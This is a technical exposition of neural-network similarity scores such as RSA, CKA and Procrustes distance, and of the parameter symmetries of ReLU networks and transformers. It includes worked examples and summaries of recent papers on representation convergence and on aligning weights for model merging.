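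Every similarity score ignores some differences between layers. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) argue that a score should stay the same under exactly the changes that leave two representations equivalent for the purpose at hand. For a ReLU layer, the changes that the next layer can always undo are reordering the neurons and multiplying each neuron's output by a positive number. The most common scores ignore a different set of changes.

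### RSM, CKA and Procrustes distance

Let H be a matrix with a row for each neuron and a column for each input. The representational similarity matrix (RSM) is

RSM = HᵀH.

Its entry in row i and column j is the dot product of the layer's activations for inputs i and j, so it is large when both inputs strongly activate the same neurons. If Q is an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the activations, then QᵀQ is the identity matrix, and

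(QH)ᵀ(QH) = HᵀQᵀQH = HᵀH.

The RSM therefore stays the same under every rotation. Its size depends only on the number of inputs, so researchers can also compare layers with different numbers of neurons. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in neuroscience in 2008, compares two RSMs. A simple version computes the correlation between the entries above the diagonals of the two matrices.

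Simon Kornblith and colleagues proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA) for comparing neural networks in 2019. It first subtracts each neuron's mean activation. If K and L are the RSMs of the two centred layers, then

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / √(⟨K, K⟩·⟨L, L⟩),

where ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of entry-by-entry products, as in weight matching. CKA is 1 when K and L are proportional and 0 when no neuron in one layer correlates with any neuron in the other.

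Procrustes distance aligns the activations themselves. It is the smallest difference that remains after the best rotation or reflection:

d(H, H′) = min over Q of ‖QH − H′‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Permutation Procrustes distance allows only reorderings, so it looks for the same one-to-one match as activation matching in Git Re-Basin.

Canonical correlation analysis is the most permissive of these methods. It finds weighted sums of neurons in each layer that correlate as strongly as possible, then averages the correlations. Maithra Raghu and colleagues argued that a score should ignore every invertible linear map, because a following linear layer could undo it. Kornblith and colleagues objected that such a score treats all full-rank representations as equivalent when a layer has more neurons than there are inputs. They also pointed out that these maps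 affect training.

The table shows which changes leave each score the same.

| Score | Reordering neurons | Rotating the layer | Scaling the whole layer | Scaling individual neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation Procrustes | yes | no | no | no |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | yes | yes | no | no |
| RSA with dot products | yes | yes | yes | no |
| CKA | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Mean canonical correlation | yes | yes | yes | yes |

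A layer with two neurons and three inputs shows the difference. The lower two rows give the activations after a rotation by about 37 degrees.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, neuron 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Original, neuron 2 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Rotated, neuron 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Rotated, neuron 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

For inputs 2 and 3, the dot product is 3 × 5 + 4 × 5 = 35 before the rotation and 0 × 1 + 5 × 7 = 35 after it. The other entries of the RSM are also unchanged, so CKA is 1 and the orthogonal Procrustes distance is 0. But no reordering makes the neurons match. The squared differences add up to 40 in the order shown and to 60 with the two neurons swapped, so the permutation Procrustes distance is √40, or about 6.3.

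Suppose that instead of rotating the layer, we double the activation of neuron 1. In a ReLU network, halving the neuron's outgoing weights keeps the function the same. The three dot products between activations for different inputs change from 15, 25 and 35 to 60, 100 and 80. The RSA correlation with the original falls from 1 to 0.5, and CKA falls to about 0.91.

Two ReLU layers can have a CKA of 1 even if their representations differ by a rotation that the next layer could not undo for every input. Networks that compute the same function can also have a CKA below 1 between their layers.

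### Scores designed for ReLU layers

Godfrey and colleagues developed two scores that stay the same under the symmetries of ReLU but not under rotation. Their version of Procrustes first divides each neuron's activations by their overall length, which removes differences in scale. It then finds the order of neurons with the smallest remaining distance δ and converts this distance into a similarity:

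1 − δ/(2√d),

where d is the number of neurons. In the example above, doubling neuron 1 gives a score of 1, and the rotation gives about 0.74.

Godfrey and colleagues applied this score to 32 pairs of Myrtle CNNs trained with different random seeds. At layer 3 in their numbering, it averaged 0.62, while orthogonal Procrustes similarity averaged 0.77. At layer 10, the averages were 0.44 and 0.51. Both scores fell with depth and rose again at the last layer, in line with the stitching penalties, which grew with depth and then shrank.

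The lower scores are consistent with the earlier finding that separately trained networks are not reordered and rescaled copies of each other. But the difference between 0.62 and 0.77 does not measure how much the networks mix features across neurons. As Godfrey and colleagues note, rotations include all reorderings and many other changes, so a search over rotations can find a closer fit than a search over reorderings, even between unrelated layers.

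One version of CKA replaces the dot product of two activation vectors x and y with the largest single product, max(x₁y₁, …, x_dy_d), after the same rescaling. Reordering the neurons does not change this maximum, but most rotations do. On Myrtle CNNs and ResNet20s, this version showed most of the same patterns as ordinary CKA, such as greater similarity between layers at the same depth. Later layers also scored as less similar between training runs.

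An earlier version of the paper claimed that this function is a positive semidefinite kernel, meaning that its values can always be written as dot products between some set of vectors. Godfrey and colleagues corrected the claim after Derek Lim sent them a counterexample. The activation vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) show the problem. The function gives 1 for each vector with itself and 1 for (1, 1) with either of the others. If these values were dot products, all three would correspond to vectors of length 1. Two vectors of length 1 whose dot product is 1 must be identical, so all three would correspond to the same vector. The function would then give 1 for (1, 0) with (0, 1), but it gives 0.

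The score still works as an experimental measure, but the theory behind CKA assumes a positive semidefinite kernel. Godfrey and colleagues call their version "somewhat non-standard and rule-bending". They suggest an alternative kernel, exp(−c·‖x − y‖₁), that is positive semidefinite and has the same symmetries. Here ‖x − y‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates. They ran only basic checks on their scores, not tests of sensitivity or specificity.

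### Function and geometry in linear networks

Choosing a score with the right invariances does not make the score a measure of what a network computes. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, demonstrate this with linear networks of the form W₂W₁x. Here the second layer can undo any invertible matrix A. If X contains the inputs, multiplying W₁ by A changes the RSM from XᵀW₁ᵀW₁X to

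XᵀW₁ᵀAᵀAW₁X.

The resulting RSM usually differs from the original unless A is a rotation or reflection. Conversely, changing only W₂ changes the network's function but not its RSM. Braun and colleagues call this a dissociation between function and representation, because either can change without the other.

Braun and colleagues derived formulas for all the weights that reach the lowest possible training error, and these weights allow almost any hidden representation. In one task, a network had to link items to their positions in a hierarchy. They found optimal weights for which the items' hidden activations trace the outline of an elephant. The representational similarity matrix was highly structured, but in a way unrelated to the hierarchy.

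In simulations where networks drifted at random through the optimal weights, correlations from representational similarity analysis (RSA) fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the networks being compared computed the same function. Linear regression, another common way of comparing representations, was also misleading. How well one layer's activations predicted another's depended mainly on which type of optimal solution each network had reached, and only slightly on whether the networks computed the same function.

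Braun and colleagues also trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons on MNIST, then changed its activations for 1,024 images until they formed a picture of two elephants. They required only that the predicted label of every training image stay the same, which is weaker than preserving the function. But they could still produce a representational similarity matrix (RSM) that did not reflect the task when they used only exact symmetries, which do preserve the function.

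### ReLU networks that solve XOR

Theiss and colleagues worked out how far exact symmetries can change the RSM of a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Their main example is the XOR task, where each input is −1 or 1 and the output is positive only when the two inputs have different signs.

The six solutions mentioned earlier came from the 296 of 1,000 training runs that reached a loss below 10⁻¹². In one of the two families, the output depends only on x₂ − x₁, and in the other it depends only on x₁ + x₂. With weights rescaled to give whole numbers, one network from each family is

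f(x) = 2·ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁ + 2) + 1,

g(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 2) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 1.

The networks f and g both give the correct output, 1 or −1, on all four inputs. At (0, 0), which is not one of those four, f gives −1 and g gives 1.

| Input | Neurons of f | Neurons of g |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | 0, 2 | 0, 0 |
| (1, −1) | 0, 0 | 2, 0 |
| (−1, 1) | 2, 4 | 2, 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0, 2 | 4, 2 |

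The RSMs of these two networks have a correlation of −0.03 on the four inputs, but RSA does not measure differences in function. We can give f a third neuron, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 2), with an outgoing weight of 0, and multiply its incoming weights and bias by any positive number c, without changing the output.

| Version of f | Correlation with the original RSM of f | Correlation with the RSM of g |
|---|---|---|
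| No third neuron | 1 | −0.03 |
| Third neuron, c = 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Third neuron, c = 2 | 0.21 | 0.97 |
| Third neuron, c = 3 | 0.08 | 0.99 |

All four versions compute exactly the same function. With c = 3, the expanded network looks almost unrelated to the original f and almost identical to g, which computes a different function. Theiss and colleagues use a similar construction but also duplicate the added neuron. Their result extends the dissociation from linear networks to nonlinear ones.

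### Essential and auxiliary parts of the RSM

One can write the RSM as a sum with one term for each neuron. If vⱼ is a column vector with neuron j's activations on all the inputs, then

HᵀH = v₁v₁ᵀ + v₂v₂ᵀ + … + vₙvₙᵀ.

Theiss and colleagues prove that every symmetry in their catalogue changes a layer's activations only by adding, duplicating or scaling features, or by undoing these operations. A feature here is one neuron's activations across the inputs. Adding a neuron with activations u adds the term uuᵀ to the sum, duplicating a neuron doubles its term, and multiplying a neuron's activations by c multiplies its term by c².

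Which neurons can be removed without changing the network's function depends on a total at each boundary, the sum of each neuron's outgoing weight times the length of its incoming weight vector. This total is the same for every network in the orbit. If it is not zero, the function bends at the boundary, so every network in the orbit must have at least one neuron there. Theiss and colleagues call such boundaries essential. If the total is zero, any neurons at the boundary either have no outgoing weight or cancel one another's bends.

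Now collect the terms that belong to the same feature. If several neurons are copies of a feature with scales α₁, α₂ and so on, their terms add up to a single term with the weight γ = α₁² + α₂² + …. The RSM therefore splits into two parts:

HᵀH = Σ γₗfₗfₗᵀ + Σ γₖuₖuₖᵀ.

The essential part on the left contains the features fₗ from essential boundaries, and the auxiliary part on the right contains all other features uₖ, including neurons with constant activations. For a given set of features, the weights γ can take any positive values without changing the function or the number of neurons.

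The function therefore determines which boundaries appear in the essential part, but not how strongly each counts. It places little restriction on the auxiliary part, except that the rest of the network must compensate for any net effect its neurons have. In the expanded version of f, the two original neurons are the essential part and the third is the auxiliary part. At c = 3, the auxiliary part dominates the RSM.

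### How much a score can vary

Theiss and colleagues fix a reference RSM, for instance one from brain recordings, and study how strongly the RSMs of networks in one orbit can correlate with it. They prove that the range of possible correlations never shrinks as the hidden layer gets wider. One can always split a neuron into two copies, each with its activations and outgoing weights divided by √2. The copies' contributions to the RSM add up to that of the original neuron, so a wider network can reproduce every score of a narrower one. The range grows with each added neuron until it reaches its final limits.

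These limits depend only on the activation function, the inputs and the reference RSM, not on the function the network computes. This is because we can add neurons with no outgoing weight to any ReLU network, and scaling can make their activations arbitrarily large relative to those of the neurons that affect the output. If the reference comes from another network with the same activation function and inputs, the upper limit is always 1, as with f and g.

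The range is as large as possible when the inputs are affinely independent, which means that none is a weighted average of the others (with negative weights allowed). Every orbit then contains networks whose correlation with any reference is arbitrarily close to 1 and others whose correlation is arbitrarily close to −1. P inputs with N numbers each can be affinely independent only if P is at most N + 1. Small sets of images are usually affinely independent.

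However, this extreme result may need a very wide layer. The theorem guarantees it for P images once the layer has P(P − 1)/2 − 1 more neurons than the smallest network in the orbit. That is 4,949 extra neurons for 100 images and 499,499 for 1,000. Fewer may be enough, but the proof does not imply that a layer of ordinary width tested on thousands of images can reach every possible score.

### Restoring a unique geometry

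The third neuron in the expanded version of f serves no purpose, and training that favours small weights would tend to remove it. Theiss and colleagues therefore consider the networks in an orbit that have the smallest sum of squared weights and biases. Under certain conditions, all of these networks have the same RSM.

A neuron at an essential boundary has an incoming vector (including the bias) of length p and an outgoing vector of length q. Rescaling can change p and q but not their product b = pq. The sum p² + q² is smallest when p = q = √b. The neuron's feature then has scale √b and contributes b·ffᵀ to the RSM, where f is the feature computed with an incoming vector of length 1. Splitting the neuron into two equal copies gives each a product of b/2, so together they still contribute b·ffᵀ, and duplication no longer changes the RSM. A neuron with no outgoing weight only increases the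 sum of squares. With c = 3, the third neuron has incoming weights of 3 and 3 and a bias of 6, which add 54 to that sum.

In the resulting RSM, each essential boundary counts in proportion to the size of its total b, which also determines how strongly the function bends there:

RSM = Σ b·(t·f⁺f⁺ᵀ + (1 − t)·f⁻f⁻ᵀ).

The sum runs over the essential boundaries, each with its own b and t. The features f⁺ and f⁻ belong to neurons that are active on opposite sides of the boundary, and t is the share of the total that goes to f⁺. The result depends on two conditions:

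- **Enough essential neurons to produce the whole function.** There must be shares between 0 and 1 for which the essential neurons also reproduce the linear part of the function, and the layer must be wide enough to hold these neurons.
- **Only one possible set of shares.** For ReLU, it is sufficient that the matrices formed by multiplying each boundary's total outgoing vector by its normalized incoming vector are linearly independent.

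The function 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) does not meet the first condition. Its slope is 1 for negative x and 2 for positive x, so the total change in slope at the bend is 1. Splitting this total between a neuron active on the right and one active on the left can give slopes between −1 and 0 on the left, but never 1.

The linear independence condition limits how many boundaries the theorem can cover, because each matrix has only one entry for every combination of an output with an input or the bias. A network with 784 inputs and 10 outputs, as for MNIST, can have at most 785 × 10 = 7,850 linearly independent matrices. If it has more essential boundaries than that, the theorem does not guarantee a unique RSM, though the RSM may still be unique. All six types of XOR solution meet both conditions, so their minimum-norm versions have a unique RSM at any width of two or more neurons.

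The unique RSM also depends on which norm one minimizes. Braun and colleagues studied a second rule for linear networks, which minimizes the squared activations plus the squared outgoing weights. Each rule gives a unique RSM that depends on the task, but the two RSMs generally differ, even when the networks compute the same function. For ReLU networks, the second rule may not select any network. Theiss and colleagues give the example of ReLU(x − 2) tested only on the inputs −1, 0 and 1. The neuron is off for all three inputs, so one can keep enlarging its incoming weights and shrinking its outgoing weight without increasing the activations.

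### How close trained networks come to the minimum norm

Weight decay penalizes the sum of squared weights, the same quantity that Theiss and colleagues minimize. It therefore pushes training towards networks whose RSM reflects their function. But training also has to fit the data, so it can end in a compromise between fitting the data and keeping the weights small, or stop before it reaches the minimum. Braun and colleagues start their MNIST networks from small weights, which tends to produce representations that reflect the task, and they note that gradient descent may favour low-norm solutions even without a penalty. Their mathematical analysis does not establish how training arrives at any particular solution.

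They identify noise in the weights as one possible source of pressure towards such solutions. In linear networks, random weight noise does the least damage when the squared activations and outgoing weights are as small as possible, because the activations multiply noise in the outgoing weights and the outgoing weights multiply noise from the incoming ones. Robustness to input noise and good performance on new data don't create this pressure, since networks with arbitrary-looking representations can do equally well on both.

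Braun and colleagues found a similar pattern in ReLU networks trained on MNIST from eight random starts. They expanded the trained networks by rescaling neurons, adding neurons without outgoing weights, or duplicating neurons. Without noise, the expanded networks had the same test error as the originals. With noise added to the weights, their error rose faster than that of the originals, though duplication did less harm because the noise in the copies partly averaged out.

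This experiment shows that compact networks have an advantage, but not that training fully exploits it. The large distortions in both papers come from weights the researchers constructed, not weights learned in training. Neither paper measures how much of the RSM in a large trained network is auxiliary, or how close the network's weights are to the minimum norm. If the auxiliary part is small and the conditions hold at least approximately, RSA may work well in practice.

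The theorems of Theiss and colleagues also cover only networks with one hidden layer. In deeper networks, hidden symmetries that involve several layers may allow further changes to the RSM. Until researchers know how large these effects are in trained networks, a high or low score describes the similarity of two sets of activations but does not by itself show whether two networks compute the same function.

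### Whether networks converge on shared representations

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that increasingly capable networks converge on a shared representation of the world. Their evidence came largely from similarity scores, which were higher for more capable models, even when an image model was compared with a text model.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out that similarity scores can rise without the representations converging. One reason is that even unrelated layers have some CKA by chance, and this chance level grows with the number of neurons relative to the number of inputs. For independent random neurons with equal variance, it is roughly d/(n + d), where d is the number of neurons in each layer and n is the number of inputs. With 1,000 inputs, layers of 100 neurons would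 score about 0.09 and layers of 1,000 neurons about 0.5.

Depth has a similar effect, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, and two with 24 layers give 576. The more comparisons there are, the higher the best score tends to be by chance.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs of one model so that its activations no longer correspond to those of the other. They recompute the score for many shuffles and take a high percentile of the results as the new zero point. If the original score is the maximum over all pairs of layers, they recompute that maximum for each shuffle.

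After this correction, the trend towards greater similarity largely disappeared for CKA and other scores that depend on all the distances between inputs. It remained for scores that count how many of an input's nearest neighbours the two models share. The chance level for these scores is low, at k/(n − 1) for k neighbours and n inputs, or 1% for 10 neighbours among 1,001 inputs. The exact distances between neighbours did not converge. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a narrower "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks converge on which inputs are close to each other but not on the overall geometry.

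Other researchers question this contrast between local and global similarity. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the scores differ in what they compare as well as in scale. Neighbour scores use only which inputs are closest, while CKA depends on how large the similarities are. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the decline in CKA can result from applying the correction to a maximum over layers, so the question of global convergence remains open. It also notes that agreement on neighbours is much weaker than the common representation the original hypothesis describes.

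Correcting similarity scores for chance does not remove the variation that parameter symmetries cause. Neighbour scores can also change while the function stays the same. In the original version of f, the inputs (−1, −1) and (1, 1) have identical activations, so each is the other's nearest neighbour. Adding the third neuron with c = 3 makes (1, −1), which belongs to the other class, the nearest neighbour of both.

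This affects the explanation of convergence more than the evidence for it. A common explanation is that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so capable networks must find similar ones. Theiss and colleagues reply that larger networks also have more ways to represent any given function. If models grow as their tasks get harder, the range of possible representations need not shrink. So if networks do converge, the demands of the task cannot be the whole explanation, and training must also favour some of the equivalent sets of weights over others, perhaps because they are smaller or more robust to noise.

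## Symmetries of transformers

Rotating the activations of a ReLU layer usually changes what the rest of the network can compute from them. But many vectors inside a transformer never pass through an activation function. The next matrix can exactly undo a rotation of these vectors, and sometimes any invertible linear transformation.

A transformer splits text into tokens and keeps a vector, called the residual stream, for each token's position. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers. Each layer reads from the residual stream and adds its output back. Attention heads move information between positions, and feedforward layers work on each position separately. After the last layer, a final matrix converts each position's vector into scores for the possible next tokens.

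### Inside an attention head

Let xᵢ be the residual vector at position i. An attention head multiplies the vectors by three matrices to get queries, keys and values:

qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ,  kⱼ = W_K xⱼ,  vⱼ = W_V xⱼ.

The dot product qᵢ·kⱼ is the attention score, which determines how much position i takes from position j. A softmax turns the scores for position i into positive attention weights that add up to 1. The head averages the values using these weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix W_O and adds it to the residual stream at position i.

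Queries and keys affect the output only through the scores, which one can also write as

qᵢ·kⱼ = xᵢᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)xⱼ.

Replacing W_Q with SW_Q and W_K with (S⁻¹)ᵀW_K leaves the product W_QᵀW_K unchanged for any invertible matrix S, because Sᵀ(S⁻¹)ᵀ is the identity matrix. Likewise, replacing W_V with TW_V and W_O with W_OT⁻¹ leaves W_OW_V unchanged for any invertible matrix T.

Suppose queries and keys have two coordinates, and S has the rows (1, 0) and (−2, 1).

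| Version | Query | Key | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 2) | (3, 1) | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Changed | (1, 0) | (5, 1) | 5 + 0 = 5 |

In the original head, the second coordinate contributes 2 of the 5 points, and a researcher might look for the property of the token that it represents. In the changed head it contributes nothing, although each pair of tokens has the same score in both heads. The function therefore doesn't determine what a single coordinate of a query vector means. It doesn't determine the angle between two queries either. The queries (1, 2) and (2, −1) are perpendicular, but S turns them into (1, 0) and (2, −5), which are not.

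The product W_QᵀW_K is the same in every version, and so are the attention scores. "This head takes information from the previous token" is a claim about scores, so it holds in every version, but "coordinate 12 of its query encodes plural nouns" does not. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage et al., 2021) named this product the QK circuit and the product W_OW_V the OV circuit. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi et al., 2025) uses the two circuits as the standard description of a head.

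Some heads also add a learned bias to their queries, keys and values. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention Is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, shows that the key bias has no effect. Adding b to every key changes all the scores for position i by the same amount, qᵢ·b, and adding a constant to all the scores does not change the softmax output. The value bias adds the same vector to the head's output at every position, because the attention weights add up to 1, so a bias on the layer's output can replace it.

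### Heads and feedforward neurons

A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so their order makes no difference. Theus and colleagues point out that a head can also be split into two heads that both keep its W_Q and W_K. If one has α times the original product W_OW_V and the other has 1 − α times that product, their outputs add up to the original head's output. Splitting a head is the attention version of duplicating a neuron and has the same consequence for ablation.

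A feedforward layer computes

W₂φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

where φ acts on every neuron separately. As in other networks, one can reorder the neurons with a permutation matrix P and, if φ is ReLU, also rescale them. The activation function therefore singles out the feedforward neurons as directions, whereas nothing in the attention computation described so far singles out the coordinates of a query.

### Rotating the residual stream

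The residual stream has no activation function of its own, but layers normalize it before reading from it. A common method is RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root mean square and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale factor:

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x/rms(x).

A rotation does not change a vector's length, so it commutes with division by the root mean square, but it does not generally commute with multiplication by the scale factors γ. Take x = (3, 4), which the division turns into about (0.85, 1.13). With γ = (1, 2), the result is (0.85, 2.26), which has length 2.42. If we first rotate x to (5, 0), the result is (1.41, 0), which has length 1.41. The lengths differ, so the second result is not a rotation of the first.

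Multiplication by a matrix W always follows normalization, so one can replace W with W·diag(γ) and set all the normalization scale factors γ to 1. After this change, any rotation or reflection O of the residual stream is a symmetry. Every matrix W that writes to the stream becomes OW, every matrix W that reads from it becomes WOᵀ, and O is applied to the embeddings too. The whole network must share one O because the stream is a sum of all the layers' outputs.

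Older transformers often use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. This subtraction is multiplication by a fixed matrix, which can be absorbed into the weights before the normalization. Saleh Ashkboos and colleagues described the rotation symmetry in 2024 in *SliceGPT*, a method for compressing language models. Theus and colleagues add that O can be a tall matrix with perpendicular columns of length 1, which makes the stream wider without changing the function.

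| Part | Change | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys | W_Q → SW_Q, W_K → (S⁻¹)ᵀW_K | Attention scores and W_QᵀW_K |
| Values and outputs | W_V → TW_V, W_O → W_OT⁻¹ | W_OW_V |
| Heads in a layer | Reordering, splitting | Sum of the heads' outputs |
| Feedforward neurons | W₁ → PW₁, b₁ → Pb₁, W₂ → W₂Pᵀ | Each neuron's activations, up to order |
| Residual stream | Writing W → OW, reading W → WOᵀ | Lengths and angles of residual vectors |

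The residual stream can be transformed in fewer ways than the queries without changing the function the model computes. The allowed rotations keep nearly parallel residual vectors nearly parallel. But a claim about one numbered coordinate, such as "dimension 300 tracks sentence length", holds only in one version of the weights. Rotating the stream by O also changes W_QᵀW_K to O(W_QᵀW_K)Oᵀ, so the individual entries of this product depend on the stream's coordinates, though the attention scores do not.

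### Rotary position encoding

Many language models now use rotary position encoding, which removes most of the query-key freedom. It divides the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and treats each pair as a plane. Before taking the dot product, it rotates the vector within each plane by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each plane. The score becomes

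qᵢᵀR(j − i)kⱼ,

where the rotation matrix R depends only on the distance between the two tokens.

An invertible matrix S must now preserve the score at every distance, which it does only if applying S before each rotation gives the same result as applying it after. Stretching one coordinate does not meet this condition. Let q = (1, 0) and k = (0, 1), and suppose S doubles the first coordinate of queries and halves that of keys. The query becomes (2, 0) and the key stays (0, 1). At a distance where R turns the key by 90 degrees, to (−1, 0), the score changes from −1 to −2.

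Within each plane, S can only rotate and scale uniformly. If it multiplies the query's part by a, it must divide the key's part by a, and it must rotate both by the same angle. Each plane therefore has two free numbers, a and the angle. Morrow concludes that a head with D-dimensional queries has D free numbers in its query-key pair instead of D², or 128 instead of 16,384 when D = 128.

A single coordinate still has no fixed meaning, because S can rotate it into the other coordinate of its plane. But S can no longer mix different planes, so each plane contributes the same amount to a score in every equivalent set of weights. A researcher can therefore claim that a head relies on its slowly rotating planes. Rotary encoding also gives the key bias an effect, because it rotates the bias by an angle that depends on the key's position. It doesn't rotate the values or outputs, so they keep all D²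 degrees of freedom.

### Multiple heads and identifiable parameters

Morrow uses these counts to argue that splitting attention into several heads makes more of its parameters identifiable. If the residual stream has E dimensions, a head has 2DE query and key weights, of which D² degrees of freedom have no effect. Designers usually choose D = E/H for H heads, so the share without effect is

D²/(2DE) = D/(2E) = 1/(2H).

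Including the values and outputs gives the same share, which is half of the weights for one head and a sixteenth for eight. In some models, a group of heads shares one set of keys, so all the heads in the group must use the same S. For one layer of Llama-2-70B, with 64 heads in 8 groups and D = 128, grouping reduces the query-key freedom from 1,048,576 to 131,072 dimensions. Rotary encoding reduces this further, by the same formula, to 8 × 128 = 1,024.

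Morrow suggests that multi-head attention may perform better partly for this reason, and not only because different heads can pick up different information. The evidence is thin. Part of it is a new look at 2020 experiments in which Srinadh Bhojanapalli and colleagues varied the head dimension and measured how well models answered questions about a text. Increasing the head dimension from 32 to the conventional 64 raised the F1 score by 0.98 points. Two further doublings added 0.09 and 0.73 points, although they made a larger share of the parameters unidentifiable. The total number of parameters also grew at every step, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of identifiability.

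A high identifiable share does not mean that a researcher can read most of the weights directly. With eight heads, fifteen sixteenths of the degrees of freedom affect the scores or outputs, but S can still change every entry of W_Q because the function constrains only the combinations of entries that make up the products.

### Aligning separately trained transformers

If two training runs end in different but equivalent coordinates, averaging their weights should work better after an alignment that uses the larger set of symmetries. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers*, tested rotations inside attention heads. For each head, they look for the rotation R that brings one model's queries and keys as close as possible to the other's. This is an orthogonal Procrustes problem with an exact solution. Leaving out biases, one computes the singular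 value decomposition

W_Q₁W_Q₂ᵀ + W_K₁W_K₂ᵀ = UΣVᵀ

and uses the product UVᵀ to align the first model with the second. The values and outputs get a rotation of their own.

The alignment brought two vision transformers closer together than reordering methods did, but it did not improve the merged models much. On CIFAR-10, simple averaging gave 7.6% accuracy without alignment and 10.2% with it, which is about chance for ten classes. With the best merging method, alignment raised accuracy from 32.1% to 32.5%.

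Zhang and colleagues also merged language models fine-tuned on different datasets. For DeBERTa models trained to find names in text, aligning the models before simply averaging their weights raised the F1 score from 27.5 to 31.3, and from 10.8 to 23.3 on text from a new source. For the smaller RoBERTa, most scores hardly changed. One likely reason is that all the RoBERTa models started from the same pretrained weights, so they already had nearly the same coordinates. Merging fine-tuned copies of one model is therefore a weak test of whether rotation matters between independent training runs.

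Theus and colleagues ran a stronger test on transformers trained from different random seeds. Their vision transformers had six layers, eight heads per layer and a 256-dimensional residual stream. Their GPT-2 models had the same number of layers and heads but a 512-dimensional residual stream, and were trained on a collection of books.

Their weight matching has a step for each symmetry. It pairs heads by comparing their QK and OV products, so it doesn't need to search for S and T. It reorders the feedforward neurons as Git Re-Basin does, and solves a Procrustes problem to find one rotation for the whole residual stream. Learned matching starts from this alignment and adjusts it to lower the loss of networks near the midpoint between the two models. The table gives the loss barriers on test data.

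| Method | Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging without alignment | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, stream only reordered | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The last two rows differ only in how the method may change the residual stream. Reordering its coordinates leaves a clear barrier, while rotating it removes the barrier for the vision transformers and most of it for GPT-2. Much of the apparent difference between these models was therefore a difference in coordinates. The remaining GPT-2 barrier is still not negligible. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, an increase of 0.41 means that the model typically assigns the correct next token about a third less probability.

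Learned matching left the pairing of heads and neurons from weight matching essentially unchanged and made only small corrections to the rotation. Without weight matching as a starting point, a loss barrier remained even after 15 epochs. So most of the alignment came from similarities in the weights themselves. This matters because learned matching could find a low loss at the midpoint without matching features, as the straight-through estimator seems to do in convolutional networks. All the models are small, and the GPT-2 result comes from a single pair of models.

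### Reordering experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, several feedforward networks, called experts, replace a single feedforward layer. A gate computes a score Wᵢx + bᵢ for each expert i and uses softmax to turn the scores into weights for combining the experts' outputs. In the sparse version, only the k experts with the highest scores contribute.

Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, prove an identifiability theorem for the gate. Reordering the experts along with their gate weights leaves the layer's function unchanged, and so does adding the same vector to every gate weight Wᵢ and the same number to every gate bias bᵢ. The theorem shows that, apart from degenerate cases, the gate has no other symmetries when all experts contribute. Two such layers with the same function must have the same number of experts, and these must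 compute the same functions up to order. Scores of 2 and 5 give the experts the same weights as scores of 102 and 105, so only the difference between two scores has a fixed meaning.

For sparse gates with k of at least 2, the theorem needs stronger conditions and fixes an expert's output only on inputs for which the gate selects that expert. A researcher who feeds an expert inputs it never receives in normal use is therefore measuring outputs that the function does not determine. With k = 1, multiplying all the gate scores by a positive number also leaves the function unchanged, and the theorem does not cover this case.

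Tran and colleagues also found low-loss paths between mixture-of-experts layers after matching the experts and their neurons. They inserted the layers into vision transformers and GPT-2 models and trained only these layers from different seeds. Four experts can be ordered in 24 ways, and a bad order gave a barrier close to that of averaging without alignment. Their two matching methods picked orders that ranked between second and fifth on average. But the rest of the network was the same in each pair, so the residual stream had the same coordinates and needed no rotation. The experiments therefore extend the earlier results on reordering to experts, but give little evidence about mixture-of-experts models trained separately from scratch.

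### What training selects

The architecture permits all these versions of a network, but training ends in one of them, and the choice need not be random. For the queries and keys, Morrow derives what plain gradient descent does. Moving along a symmetry leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient has no component in that direction. It follows that, for very small steps, the matrix

W_QW_Qᵀ − W_KW_Kᵀ

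keeps its starting value throughout training. The random starting weights therefore help determine which version training selects.

Weight decay shrinks this matrix towards zero, which favours weights in which queries and keys are balanced. It does not favour any particular rotation, because rotating both the query and key matrices leaves their sums of squares unchanged. So neither the architecture nor weight decay gives any reason for individual coordinates to be special.

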